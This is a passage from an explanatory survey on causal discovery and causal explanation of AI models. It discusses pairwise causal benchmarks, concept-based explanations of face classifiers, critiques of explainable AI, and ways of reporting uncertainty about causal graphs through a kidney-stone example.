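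*CausalBN-Bench* (2024) centers on the distinction between judging pairs of variables and the harder task of drawing a whole graph. Ten variables form 45 pairs. If a model judges each pair correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get four or five wrong on average and has less than a 1% chance of getting them all right. A hundred variables form 4,950 pairs, though the survey mentions a search method in which the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

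Correct answers about each pair of variables can still fail to determine the causal graph. A model may correctly answer that distraction causes sudden lane changes, that lane changes cause collisions, and that distraction causes collisions. All three answers are true whether distraction causes collisions only through lane changes or also directly, so they don't show how much a lane-keeping device would help.

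Researchers still test models on pairs, as in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026), but some now test the whole process of drawing a causal conclusion from data. In *Multi-Agent LLMs to Assist Causal Reasoning in Science*, Jin describes the benchmark CauSciBench, which uses causal questions from published research. AI systems failed systematically on it when the data contained realistic confounding. They made mistakes in determining whether and how the data could answer the question, and in choosing a method of calculation. Jin doesn't name the models or give scores in the abstract, so it is hard to know how the strongest current models would do.

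Jin proposes dividing the work among several AI agents and checking each part. One tool, DoVerifier, tests a language model's causal claims against the formal rules for the do-operator. This can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the graph, but the graph could still be wrong. If the graph showed stone size as a result of the treatment, the unadjusted comparison would pass the check, and the system would recommend B.

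### When the input is a picture or a text

All of these methods work only if someone has already chosen the variables. A loan application comes with entries such as income and savings, but an X-ray consists of pixels and a medical note consists of words. Textbooks don't describe what causes a single pixel to be grey, so people first have to translate such inputs into concepts.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, demonstrate one way to do this with a network that classifies photographs of faces as young or old:

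1. **Choose the concepts.** They used a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which came with labels for 40 attributes, such as grey hair and glasses. They kept a few attributes that correlated strongly with the one the network predicts.
2. **Draw the graph.** An algorithm found which concepts depended on one another, and a language model decided which way the arrows should point. The researchers added some constraints of their own.
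3. **Write the equations.** They chose equations that fitted the data and seemed reasonable.
4. **Edit the photograph.** A second network redraws the face with a concept changed, along with any effects the causal model predicts. The classifier then judges the new picture.

Among people without grey hair whom the classifier considered young, adding grey hair changed the result to "old" for 32% (58% of men and 18% of women). Adding glasses changed the result for only 0.2%.

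The graph matters when one concept affects others. Bjøru and colleagues also explained a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. In their graph, makeup changes how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows look. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding makeup would reverse the label in 41% of cases if the look of the nose and eyebrows changed too, but in only 35% if nothing else changed.

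The second graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, but Bjøru and colleagues doubt that gender directly makes anyone smile. If social expectations lead women and men to smile at different rates, the arrow is an acceptable shorthand. If the difference comes from the selection of photographs, the arrow shouldn't be there. For that reason, the researchers left out an arrow between gender and age, even though the two are correlated in the data. The language model's choice of an arrow's direction can't establish which explanation is correct.

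The list of concepts limits what an explanation can reveal. If the list for the pneumonia network included only lung findings, the explanation could not include the scanner's mark, even if the network responded only to that mark. Bjøru and colleagues therefore warn against choosing concepts based on what ought to matter.

The edited pictures can mislead too. The only age labels are "young" and "old", so the editing network may make someone near the boundary look slightly younger while it changes something else. The explanation would then be wrong about which concept had the effect. The pictures with grey hair were also of poorer quality than the others, which may have affected the 32% figure.

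Programs can search for concepts inside a network without labels. In *From Opaque Representations to Causal Concepts*, the machine learning researcher Pradeep Ravikumar asks when people should trust what these programs find. Ravikumar answers with a mathematical condition for when the data determine the concepts. The guarantees become much stronger if researchers know a little about causes, such as which variable an experiment changed.

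The same difficulty arises with text. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a study of a language model that chose which type of brain scan a patient should have. An explanation method highlighted words whose removal made the model much less accurate, but experts found that it often missed the decisive medical concepts and picked out generic terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the highlighting misrepresented the model's reasoning. But it may have correctly shown that the model relied on poor clues, since removing those words made the model less accurate.

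### Incomplete causal models and wrong ones

Afroogh and colleagues doubt that causal methods can solve explainable AI's problems. They argue that any causal claim depends on assumptions about confounders, measurement and the form of the causal model, and on experiments or something close to them. With deep learning and large numbers of variables, these conditions are "often nontrivial to meet". They would treat scores for input features as hints about what to investigate, and would have qualified experts test a system's outputs instead of explaining its workings to users.

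Causal knowledge is much harder to get about the world than about a neural network, because researchers can experiment on the network directly. Karimi describes tracing a network's parts as exact causal discovery.

Karimi is also one of the many co-authors of *Beyond Explainable AI*. This is less surprising than it seems, because Karimi's own paper acknowledges that the true causal model is hard to obtain and criticizes the field for barely trying to obtain it.

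One reply to the sceptics is that a partial causal model is still better than none. The bank that knew only that a pay rise wouldn't reduce savings could still give safe advice. In the makeup example, Bjøru and colleagues calculated the result under every set of equations that fits both their graph and the data, and it always lay between 40% and 44%. Treating the concepts as unrelated gave 35%. Leaving causes out is therefore also a causal assumption, and here it gave a worse result than admitting that the equations are unknown.

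However, the range from 40% to 44% holds only if the graph is correct, and a wrong graph can be worse than none. Suppose the treatment had changed the size of the kidney stones. A doctor with no causal model would compare the overall success rates and correctly choose B. A doctor whose graph wrongly showed size influencing the choice of treatment would adjust for size and choose A.

The reply therefore holds for causal models that leave the unknown parts unspecified, but not for a graph that looks complete because a program or a language model filled in every arrow. The sceptics are right to distrust such graphs until someone has checked them.

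### Reporting doubt about the graph

A range such as 40% to 44% tells the reader about doubt over the equations but nothing about doubt over the arrows. To show the latter, an analyst can repeat the calculation for every graph that experts consider plausible. For the kidney stones, this gives:

| Assumption about stone size | Better treatment |
|---|---|
| It influenced the choice of treatment | A, by about 5 percentage points |
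| It resulted from the treatment | B, by about 5 percentage points |

The analyst shouldn't average these results. The average is close to zero, which would suggest that the treatments are about equally good, and that is wrong under both assumptions. A useful explanation would give both answers and add that which one is correct depends on when the measurement was taken. If every plausible graph led to the same treatment, the explanation could recommend it and mention that the choice of graph made no difference.

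Readers should also learn where a decisive arrow in a causal diagram came from. A randomised trial is much better evidence than a sentence on a website or a language model's guess, but an arrow based on any of them looks the same. Links to sources, like those of Lin and colleagues, would be an easy way to show this.

Kleinberg and Marsh found that even a little irrelevant causal information leads to worse decisions, so listing every doubt would overwhelm people. An explanation can leave out any arrow that wouldn't change the answer if it were wrong. A doctor might then read: "The new drug probably caused this patient's low blood pressure. This assumes that the infection hadn't already lowered it. A reading from before the first dose would show whether it had."
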